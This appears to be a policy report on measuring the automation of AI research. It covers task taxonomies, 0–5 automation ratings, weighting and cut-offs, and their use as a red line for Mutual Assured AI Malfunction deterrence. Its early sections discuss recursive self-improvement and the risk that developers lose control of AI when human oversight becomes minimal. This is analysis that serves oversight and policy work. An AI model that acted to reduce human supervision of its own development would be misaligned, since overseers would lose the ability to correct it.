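# Dividing AI research into tasks and weighting them in automation thresholds

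## Why a share of automated tasks might serve as a red line

AI research, which companies and governments often call AI R&D, is the work of developing and improving AI systems. It includes both science and engineering, and work on both safety and capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try first. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

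*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts only the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems as AI research. A laboratory that had automated all of its capabilities work and none of its safety work would be fully automated by CSET's definition, but only partly automated by the wider definition that includes safety work.

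Automating AI research means having AI systems carry out parts of it. This ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to, as Chan and colleagues describe it, teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. Most of the automation that companies now report falls between the two and relies on agents, AI systems that do multi-step work with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. On 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, published a short guide to the subject, *Technical primer*. The primer equates full automation with a process that needs no human intervention, and gives its common name as recursive self-improvement.

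### How full automation could speed up progress

The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

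The present-day version requires only that the AI be good at AI research. Better AI systems find improvements to the software, which yield still better systems that find further improvements. Copying adds to the effect. Training a human researcher takes years, but a laboratory can copy an automated one as often as its computing power allows, and the copies work around the clock and much faster than people do.

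Several things could slow this feedback loop. Experiments need computing power, which a laboratory does not gain by adding researchers. Chan and colleagues also note that AI can be hard to integrate into an organisation, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible. The experts at CSET's workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. New data on automation may not settle their disagreement, because the rival forecasts rest on different assumptions about how AI research works and may all fit the same data. CSET concludes that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

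Partial automation may already be speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with writing code. Salvaggio, who reports the estimate, notes that Anthropic commissioned it and that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to it. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good part of the acceleration happens while people are still running the laboratory, which is a problem for a red line set at the point when they stop.

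### The proposal to deter it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for such a line. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state tried to build a superintelligence, rival great powers would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because sole possession might let that state dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. The options for sabotage escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

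The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited because a state retaliates after an attack under MAD but acts beforehand under MAIM, based on its own judgment of how far a rival has progressed. MAIM therefore depends on what the state takes as the sign that a rival's project has become intolerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues single out automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that can do AI research. Even if the copies speed up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress fits into a year. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that other states have reason to fear this. The first developer to start a recursion might gain a lead that nobody could close. It might also lose control of the AI it was building, since human oversight would be minimal while AI systems designed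 their own successors. Losing control would endanger allies as well as rivals.

Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that any state could get so far ahead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a decisive one. Whether it could depends on the size of the speed-up, which CSET's experts could not agree on. But a government can plan against a large speed-up without being convinced that it will happen. Leading AI companies say they are working towards automated research, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

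The recursion is important to the strategy, but Hendrycks and colleagues give no measurable definition of it. They describe it as "fully autonomous" AI research and development, as opposed to present AI-assisted research. An appendix lists it among the most dangerous capabilities, alongside expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack, but also gives no measure of how automated a laboratory's research is. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, likewise finds the red line imprecise. It quotes a later post in which Hendrycks gave the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

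The example does contain a number, but it is a count of AI systems, and a large fleet can work under close human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 agents in the company's research organisation were already putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and that people were still setting the priorities. So only the word "fully" separates the forbidden activity from the permitted one, and nobody has said how to check whether it applies.

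### Why both sides have to recognise the line

Deterrence attaches a threat to a condition, the red line. MIRI lists seven requirements for deterrence to work, and three concern the red line: a state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and each must be able to communicate it clearly to the other. The threatened state has to know what to refrain from and how close it already is to the line, and the state making the threat has to know when to act. If they interpret the same facts differently, one may bomb a data centre that the other believed was allowed.

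Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says it has succeeded partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Research automation is gradual, with each new model taking over a little more of the work, so rival states have no obvious moment to begin sabotage. MIRI warns that this invites salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to seem to justify a response.

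Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required exact lines drawn in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts also routinely apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". Ambiguity can even help deterrence, since a cautious opponent will stay further from a limit if it doesn't know exactly where the limit is.

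This is a fair point about precision, but the cyber example makes the case look stronger than it is. An attack that blacks out a country happens at a definite time, and the only ambiguity is how much damage is too much. With research automation, it can also be unclear whether anything has happened at all. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague. They write that a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be too empty to shape anyone's expectations. They want states to begin with a loose line and sharpen it through continuing talks, which would need some quantity to discuss.

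"Fully automated" is only a slightly better red line than "AGI". If it means no human intervention, as AISI defines it, a laboratory can very easily avoid crossing the line. Having one person approve the computing budget each month counts as human intervention, and a laboratory that feared sabotage could employ someone just to do that. If the term is read more loosely, it is unclear how much human involvement is too little to count. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, addresses the same difficulty by asking how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

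Developments by late 2026 make the literal reading look worse. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes such a researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. AISI reports that agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. It adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

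OpenAI says it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. If it succeeds, the company might have most of the acceleration that rival governments fear, but its research would still not be fully automated by the literal definition.

The literal line also comes late. MIRI objects that waiting for the deployment of automated researchers leaves almost no margin for error. The size of that margin depends on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic of the proposal, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would be too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could use the same inspection arrangements to enforce an earlier one. But an earlier line has to fall somewhere in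 the range of partial automation, so setting it requires a scale for how much of the research is automated.

### The task share

A natural scale is the fraction of the work that AI does. Divide AI research into tasks, each a unit of work with its own input and output, such as debugging a training run. Give each task an automation score between 0 and 1 that records how far AI performs it. Give each a weight for how much it counts. The task share is then

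$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks on the list, $a_i$ is the automation score of task $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. $S$ is the sum of each task's score multiplied by its weight. Because the weights add up to 1, $S$ also ranges from 0, when AI does none of the work, to 1, when AI does all of it.

A share of automated tasks has some advantages as a red line. It adds up small steps toward automation, so a state that objects to no single step can still object to the total. Negotiators can set the line below full automation, at 0.7 or 0.95 for example, to leave themselves time to react. And when two governments disagree about whether a laboratory has crossed the line, they can at least identify the task they disagree about.

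Using a share of tasks as the red line does not make a laboratory's work easier to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A task share needs more detailed observation than most measures, because the evidence consists of who did what inside a company. METR was working for Anthropic when it made its estimate, yet Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from the published version. A foreign intelligence service would start with less access than METR had. Chan and colleagues doubt that any single figure can track automation and its effects, and recommend following several measures together, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes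 to capital.

The formula itself is simple arithmetic. The difficulty is in four choices that someone has to make before there is anything to multiply.

Measuring the share of automated tasks starts with a list of tasks, whose makers decide how finely to divide the work and whether to include safety research. Such lists already exist, including one from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI has used to classify what its agents do. The share can then differ greatly depending on whether a task counts as automated when an agent can do it in a test, does it routinely in daily work, or does it without human intervention. Over a recent six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

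The choice of weights can affect the score more than anything else. Suppose a list has only two tasks, debugging training runs and deciding which projects to continue. AI does all of the first, which scores 1, and none of the second, which scores 0. If debugging has a weight of 0.9 and deciding has 0.1, $S$ is 0.9. Swapping the weights lowers $S$ to 0.1 without any change in the laboratory's work. Hours of work might justify the first set of weights, and influence on the pace of progress might justify the second. A state that wants to keep building AI will prefer the second set because its lower score is less likely to cross the red line.

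The last choice is the cut-off, the value of $S$ at which the threat takes effect. Setting it at 1 restores the literal reading of "fully automated", which a state could avoid meeting by keeping a token human supervisor. Any lower value leaves some work to humans, and it then matters a great deal which work that is. AI companies have written thresholds for automated research into their own safety policies, but those policies require a company that crosses one to strengthen its safeguards, whereas a state that crossed this one would risk an attack.

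## How AI research is divided into tasks

A task taxonomy is an organised list of the tasks that make up AI research, usually with broad categories divided into narrower ones. Published taxonomies differ in how many tasks they list, where they draw the boundaries between tasks, and whether they treat deciding what to work on as a separate task. A small project illustrates the work that a taxonomy has to divide.

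### One project from start to finish

Suppose a lab trains its language models on text in random order, and a researcher wonders whether the models would learn more if the hardest text came last.

The project begins with ideation, which draws on the results of earlier experiments, published papers and a hunch about where the current method falls short. The researcher thinks about why the order of the training text might matter and checks whether anyone has already tried changing it. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers about their work, and seven mentioned studying what others had done, typically early in a project. Ideation produces a testable hypothesis that, for the same training cost, models trained on the hardest text last will do better on tests of reasoning.

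In experiment design, the researcher turns the hypothesis into a plan. They pick a model small enough to train cheaply, plan a comparison group trained on the same text in random order, and decide in advance how many runs to do and which tests will count. One of Owen's interviewees described the aim as an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, so that the result distinguishes between the competing hypotheses.

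The researcher starts coding from the plan and the laboratory's existing training software. The new code has to score every document for difficulty, sort the text by score and feed it to the model in that order. It will probably not work the first time. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Another described looking for a fault by running the program on a single machine, checking that it worked there, and then gradually adding complications. The coding produces a working program and a sorted dataset.

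Running the experiments requires the program, the dataset and a block of time on the laboratory's chips. Someone schedules the runs, launches them, watches the measurements for signs of trouble and restarts a run when a machine fails. This takes little work with one small model, but on a large cluster it can take up much of the day. One interviewee kept a big spreadsheet of every planned experiment and when it was due to run. The output is a set of trained models, with logs and test scores.

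In the analysis, the researcher compares the two groups of models, checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and reads individual answers. Suppose the models trained on the hardest text last score slightly higher, but the researcher notices that this text contains a lot of computer code. The benefit may come from training on code late rather than from the text's difficulty, so the analysis produces a tentative conclusion and a new question.

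Somebody now has to decide what to do with the tentative conclusion. The laboratory could repeat the experiment on a much larger model, investigate the code first, build the change into its next main model, or drop the idea. This task is called research direction, and it involves deciding which questions to pursue, which projects to continue, and where to put people and computing power. The inputs are the tentative conclusion, the results of rival projects and the computing budget, and the output is a decision that assigns people and chips. The project also depended on research direction at the start, when someone let a researcher spend several weeks on the order of the training text rather than something else.

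Real projects rarely go through these steps in sequence. Owen stresses that the workflow is recursive, with whole cycles of research nested inside single steps. If the training runs keep crashing halfway, for example, the researcher debugs them by forming a hypothesis about the cause, devising a test, running it and interpreting the result. Occasionally, debugging changes the project. If the runs crash because difficult documents are much longer than the rest, length becomes another possible explanation for the original result.

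### Five published lists

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations. The closest O\*NET OnLine entry to an AI researcher is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which lists 15 tasks. About half are management or coordination, such as scheduling work, taking part in staffing decisions and preparing budgets. None mentions an experiment. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that the tasks are far too broad to track research automation. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," would cover the whole project on text order. Epoch AI therefore proposes a similar list for AI research alone.

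Owen's list of six areas of work is based on recurring themes in one-hour interviews with eight researchers. Most of the areas divide further. Creating hypotheses, for example, consists of high-level planning (which direction to take) and detailed planning (what to try next). Designing experiments covers building a first working version, making an existing system faster or more efficient, and debugging, so Owen counts coding as part of design.

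The choice of interviewees affected Owen's list of tasks. Owen divides running experiments into organising the computing resources and monitoring the runs, a distinction that came up in only two of the eight accounts. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate set of tasks, while those directly involved in large ones described running them as a significant challenge. Interviews with eight researchers from small university groups might have produced a list that did not divide this work at all, although it is a large and expensive part of AI research at a company with enormous clusters.

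Chan and colleagues use four stages that roughly follow Owen but leave out communication and the study of other people's work. They include both in a longer list of 11 activities, which they suggest for tracking how researchers spend their time. Three of the 11 exist only because of AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging its behaviour.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that automate academic research. It divides the research process into four phases and eight stages, from the first idea to the conference poster.

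| List | How its makers arrived at it | Main divisions | Finer divisions | Where the decision to expand or drop a project falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET OnLine | One entry in a database of US occupations | None | 15 tasks | Spread over several tasks, including evaluating project plans, scheduling work and managing budgets |
| Owen | Interviews with eight researchers | Creating hypotheses; designing experiments; running experiments; analysing results; communication; studying other work | 11 subtasks | High-level planning, under creating hypotheses |
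| Chan and colleagues | Adapted from Owen | Coming up with and prioritising ideas; designing experiments; running experiments; analysing results | Examples within each stage, and a separate list of 11 activities | Coming up with and prioritising ideas |
| Kong and colleagues | Survey of AI tools for academic research | Creation; writing; validation; dissemination | 8 stages: idea generation; literature review; coding and experiments; tables and figures; paper writing; peer review; rebuttal and revision; posters, slides and other formats | No stage of its own; idea generation is the nearest |
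| Epoch AI | Literature review and brainstorming | Decide; Design; Build; Run; Analyze; Communicate | More than 60 tasks, in subcategories | Decide |

The differences are large enough to change what a task share would measure. In the list by Kong and colleagues, the coding, running and analysis of the project on text order all fall within one stage, "coding and experiments". Four of the other stages cover writing, defending and publicising a paper. That suits academics, whose product is the paper, but a company that builds a better training method into its next model without publicising it may never do any of those four. If every stage counted equally, automating posters and slides would raise the task share as much as automating all the coding, experiments and interpretation of results.

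Even surveys with the same academic focus divide the work differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) has six stages, beginning with literature review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) has ten and puts idea generation before literature review. Its last stage, "closed loop", appears from its name to describe whether a system can continue from one round of research to the next, which is not really a task.

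The lists also differ in how they treat research direction. Owen groups it with having ideas, as do Chan and colleagues. If AI at a laboratory proposed a thousand hypotheses a day and people chose which ten to test, an assessor using either list would have to give a single score to an activity that is only half automated. Epoch AI has a separate category for deciding, so the laboratory would score high on producing ideas and low on choosing between them. Separate scores would be considerably more useful to a state that wants to know who controls a rival's research.

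None of the five has a main division for safety work, which is understandable because safety researchers also write code and run and analyse experiments. But a red line that covered only capabilities research, as in CSET's definition, would need a second label on every task to record its purpose. Chan and colleagues draw the same distinction by comparing teams, for example by asking safety researchers and pre-training researchers separately how much AI speeds them up.

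### How Epoch AI built its list

Epoch AI organises its list in three levels. The six categories divide into subcategories, and these into tasks, each with a description, a concrete example and a rating from 0 to 5 for how far AI already automates it. OpenAI, which has used the list to classify its agents' work, summarises the categories as follows:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
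- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the serving of models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category has its own inputs and outputs. In Epoch AI's example for Run, the input is a benchmark with all its supporting software, and the output is a set of final results.

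The Run category has three subcategories. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs, and catching and fixing problems as they emerge. Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large clusters of chips working, well used and quick to recover from failures. Inference reliability engineering means keeping the service that runs finished models for users stable and fast.

The project on text order needs a working cluster, which it shares with every other project in the laboratory, and someone to monitor its runs. It has little use for inference reliability engineering. But a laboratory whose research depends on thousands of agents has to serve the models those agents run on, and an outage would stop the research. One could argue that a list meant for a red line should leave this entry out, because keeping a chatbot online for customers is not AI research. The case for keeping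 it gets stronger as AI does more of the work.

Epoch AI split a task if it contained parts that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. Owen's interviews suggest that planning has such parts. The interviewees' accounts made high-level planning look hard to automate, because it demands deep reasoning and novel ideas. The interviewees disagreed about detailed planning, some of which researchers already delegate, as when a student carries out an adviser's project idea. A single entry for "planning" might keep a middling score for years without showing that AI had taken over one part and not the other.

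A weakness of the rule is that it depends on a forecast of AI progress. Two people with different expectations about AI will divide the same job differently, and if progress surprises them, both will have divided it in the wrong places. The rule also does not make clear when to stop dividing. Monitoring a run, for example, could be split into noticing an odd measurement, finding the cause, choosing a remedy and applying it, and AI might well take over these four tasks at different times.

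Epoch AI divided tasks that need research taste especially finely because people disagree about taste, which is skill at picking ideas and experiments that turn out to be worth running. One example it gives is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on a mass of text. Dividing taste up may make some of the disagreement testable. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Someone could accept that result and still doubt that AI can tell which questions are worth asking. If taste were a single entry, the two sides would be arguing about different skills.

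When tasks are weighted equally, dividing one more finely also increases its share of the total. In a list of 60 tasks, "exercise research taste" accounts for less than 2%. If it is split into five, the list has 64 tasks and taste makes up almost 8%, even though the research itself hasn't changed.

Epoch AI also considered organising the list by the stages of a model's development: pre-training, post-training and inference (running the finished model). It decided against this for two reasons. Tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under every stage, and some tasks would not fit under any, partly because real training is now much more complicated than three steps in sequence. The repetition would have seriously distorted a task share, because an agent that learned to write experiment code could probably do so at all three stages, and one advance would be counted three times.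 Epoch AI adds that a division by stage might still be workable, and describes its own list as a first attempt that needs corrections from people in the field.

### Work that is hard to put on a list

The formula for a task share assumes that tasks are separate, so that each can have its own score and weight, but they often overlap. Owen found that planning overlapped so much with experiment design and with studying other work that it was unclear how to measure the time spent on it. Debugging is part of every other task. Owen argues that coding and debugging are separable at their extremes, which is probably true, but most of the work falls between those extremes.

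Sometimes nobody can tell whether a task is engineering or research until it is finished. Piskala gives an example in *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026). A team training a model on many machines may want to reduce the time the machines spend exchanging updates. One solution is to make the exchange faster, which is ordinary systems engineering. Another is to change the training method so that the machines exchange updates less often, which is closer to research. The request is the same in both cases, and part of the skill is seeing which solution is better.

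Job titles do not help separate research from engineering. According to Piskala, Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same title and says that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering." Other leading companies keep separate titles but expect overlapping skills. Much of Piskala's evidence comes from job advertisements and companies' descriptions of themselves, which show what employers ask for rather than how people spend their time. Even so, an inspector could not determine what share of a laboratory's work was engineering by counting its engineers.

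Coordination poses a different problem, because a task is supposed to have its own output, and the main product of good coordination is that other tasks go well. A five-minute conversation that stops two teams from running the same expensive experiment leaves no output of its own. Six of Owen's eight interviewees talked about the importance of communication, mostly meaning informal collaboration within a project. One described having to catch up on messages because other people couldn't continue their work without answers. Epoch AI's Communicate category includes the visible part of coordination, such as reporting findings and giving feedback. Epoch AI also criticizes the benchmarks behind popular forecasts for leaving out work such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

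Research direction is difficult to list as a task because so many people do a little of it. A chief scientist may decide how to divide the chips between teams. At lower levels, Owen found that the distinction between high-level and detailed planning roughly matched the contributions of senior advisers and their juniors, and Piskala notes that engineers help to shape research directions with practical advice. The researcher on the text-order project decides all day which oddity to look into, which run to stop early and which result to mention to the boss. Few of these choices would appear in a record of decisions, but together they may steer the laboratory as much as the chief scientist does.

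One response is to list only the major decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power between teams, and deploying a model. Their draft questions break each decision into parts and cover whether AI generated the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. This is more informative than a single entry for "deciding", which would record a manager as the decision-maker even if they approved every recommendation unread. However, companies would first have to define which decisions count as high-stakes, and smaller choices would remain unlisted.

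### Tasks that disappear and tasks that appear

All of these lists start from research as people do it, but automation changes which tasks need doing. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarises the main findings of an experiment. People need such memos because they cannot read each other's minds or go through every log. AI systems might share information in some other way, which would make the memo unnecessary rather than automated.

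Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. It isn't obvious how to record this change, because the troubleshooting still happens, with agents doing more of it, but people have largely stopped explaining faults to one another.

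New tasks also appear. Chan and colleagues expect people to shift towards checking that experiments have been designed and run correctly, and say that reviewing AI logs could grow substantially. They also warn that staff surveys can miss both the tasks that disappear and the new ones. Researchers may not report time saved on a task they no longer consider part of their job, and a questionnaire with fixed categories cannot record work that did not exist when it was written.

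A task share depends on how the task list is updated when tasks become unnecessary or new ones appear. Suppose a list has ten equally weighted tasks, six of which AI does completely and four of which people do. The share is 0.6. Then two of the six automated tasks become unnecessary, as the memo might. If the people who maintain the list still count those two as automated, the share stays at 0.6. If they delete them, AI does four of the eight remaining tasks, and the share falls to 0.5. If they then add two new tasks that people do, such as directing agents and checking their output, the share falls to 0.4.

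No task has passed back from AI to people. The error can also go the other way. If one of the four tasks that people did becomes unnecessary, deleting it raises AI's share from 0.6 to 0.67, though AI has taken on nothing new.

Freezing the task list would prevent these jumps and keep the figures comparable from year to year. But the list would become less accurate as laboratories changed, and it would leave out the supervision of AI, which may be the main thing people still do. Revising the list would keep it accurate, but governments could dispute each revision. A state close to the red line would have a strong incentive to identify new human tasks, because adding them would lower its measured level of automation.

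To keep the study manageable, Owen excluded work that can affect AI research without being part of an AI researcher's job, such as designing chips and inventing new numerical methods. But Owen notes that AI has already helped to design chips and to find more efficient ways of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computation in training. Such advances would speed up AI research without changing the score of any task on Owen's list.

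Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case a list based on human workflows "would completely miss the action." AutoML, software that automates well-defined steps such as choosing a type of model and tuning its settings, is a modest precedent. Researchers once chose these settings from experience, but the software can try many combinations and keep the best. If experiments became cheap enough, a laboratory could treat research ideas the same way and test nearly all of them, good and bad. It would then have little need for research taste, yet an assessor going down the list would still find that AI had not automated research taste.

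## Scoring tasks and counting them equally

Once a laboratory's work is listed as tasks, each task needs an automation score, $a_i$. Epoch AI scored its own list on the most detailed published scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research.

### A scale from 0 to 5

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
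| 1, marginal | Occasionally helps to look something up, brainstorm or polish a write-up | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
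| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Suppose the task is to fix a broken data pipeline. It scores 2 if an engineer looks for the fault and asks an AI to explain an error message. It scores 3 if the AI writes the patch but the engineer decides what to try next. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic that fits 4: Claude, the company's model, diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The task would score 5 if Claude did the same work but deployed the fix without asking. The difference between 4 and 5 can therefore depend on a company's approval rules, even when the AI's abilities are the same.

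Each rating still has to be converted to a number between 0 and 1. The simplest method is to choose a cut-off and give a task 1 if its rating is at or above it and 0 otherwise. The score can depend heavily on the cut-off, as it would with Anthropic's figures. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its research AI performs. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work in August, leading 26% of it and running none of it autonomously.

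If "automated" means a rating of 3 or more, AI had automated over 90% of Anthropic's research. The share was 26% if it means 4 or more, and zero if it means 5. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take, but it uses the same weights at every cut-off, so the differences come entirely from how "automated" is defined.

The cut-off also determines whether anyone sees a trend. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share of work Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26%. A rival government that counted only autonomous tasks would have recorded zero in both February and August and missed the increase.

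A cut-off of 5 has the same weakness as the literal reading of "fully automated". If people supervised and approved everything that OpenAI's planned automated researcher did, all of its tasks could rate 4. The laboratory's task share would then be 100% with a cut-off of 4 and zero with a cut-off of 5.

One could avoid cut-offs by dividing each rating by 5, so that a task at 3 scores 0.6. If exactly 90% of Anthropic's work rated 3 or higher, its share would be between 0.59 and 0.63, depending on how the remaining tenth was spread over the lower ratings. This method uses more of the information in the ratings, but it assumes every step on the scale is worth the same. Moving from "not used" to "marginal" changes almost nothing about how a laboratory works, but moving from 4 to 5 removes the person who approves the output.

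Laboratories with the same average can also differ in ways that matter to a rival. If every task at a laboratory rates 3, its share is 0.6 and its people closely direct all of the work. If 60% of equally weighted tasks rate 5 and the rest rate 0, the share is also 0.6, but the laboratory has fully automated most of its tasks. Publishing the share of tasks that reach each cut-off rating would distinguish the two cases.

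The ratings depend on judgment. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective" and suggests that internal benchmarks could improve them. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

That makes it feasible to rate a whole company's research, but the result depends heavily on how the grader interprets a few words. A task scores 3 if AI does "large chunks" of it and 4 if AI completes "most" of it. At least 64% of Anthropic's work scored 3 in August. If a more generous grader had moved a quarter of that work up to 4, the share that Claude led would have risen from 26% to 42%. A rival government has a reason to prefer the more generous grader, and neither side is likely to accept the other's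 AI as the judge.

### What AI can do and what people use it for

A rating can describe what AI is able to do or what it does in practice. Tests that give agents a research project measure ability. Anthropic's index measures practice, because it is based on records of the company's work. A laboratory can score much higher on one than on the other.

A company's own rules can limit how much it uses a model, even when the model is able to do more. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. The rule made Astra harder to use but no less capable. If a laboratory restricted its best agents in this way, a score based on use could fall, though the laboratory could reverse the change by lifting the restriction.

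A rival has reason to care about ability, because a laboratory that holds back agents capable of doing all of its research could fully automate as soon as it decided to. The argument against judging by ability is that the threat is meant to make states hold back. If a state came under threat as soon as its AI was capable enough, it would gain nothing by refraining from using it. Ability is also hard to establish without use, since a test covers only the tasks its designers thought of.

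A laboratory could also use AI more than its ability warrants, for example by running agents around the clock on work that people then throw away. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI points out that runtime measures activity and is by itself little evidence of quality, and researchers interviewed for the same report complained about "AI slop".

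OpenAI has also sorted its agents' output into the categories on Epoch AI's list, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction.

The token count is weak evidence that AI does hardly any of the planning, though that may be true. An automation score measures how much of a task agents do instead of people, but the token count measures how agents divide their output between tasks. Code takes thousands of lines, and a decision to double a team's computing power takes one sentence. If an agent made every such decision at OpenAI, planning might still account for very few tokens.

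### Success with and without help

For its September report, OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups, though people intervened at least once in more than half of the recent successes in the four-to-eight-hour group.

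The score depends heavily on whether successes that involved human intervention count. If agents succeeded at 60% of the tasks in a group, and people intervened in more than half of those successes, the agents completed fewer than 30% of the tasks unaided. The "more than half" figure also counts all interventions equally, though telling an agent to carry on is much less help than spotting that it has misunderstood the experiment.

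The September rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. That is sensible for measuring success, but the omitted tasks may well differ from the rest. It is much harder to tell whether an agent drew the right lesson from an ambiguous experiment than whether a program runs. If agents are worse at interpreting ambiguous experiments, leaving out the uncertain cases makes them look better than they are.

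In November, OpenAI published estimates of success without any human intervention, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Tasks given to agents | Period | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
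| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

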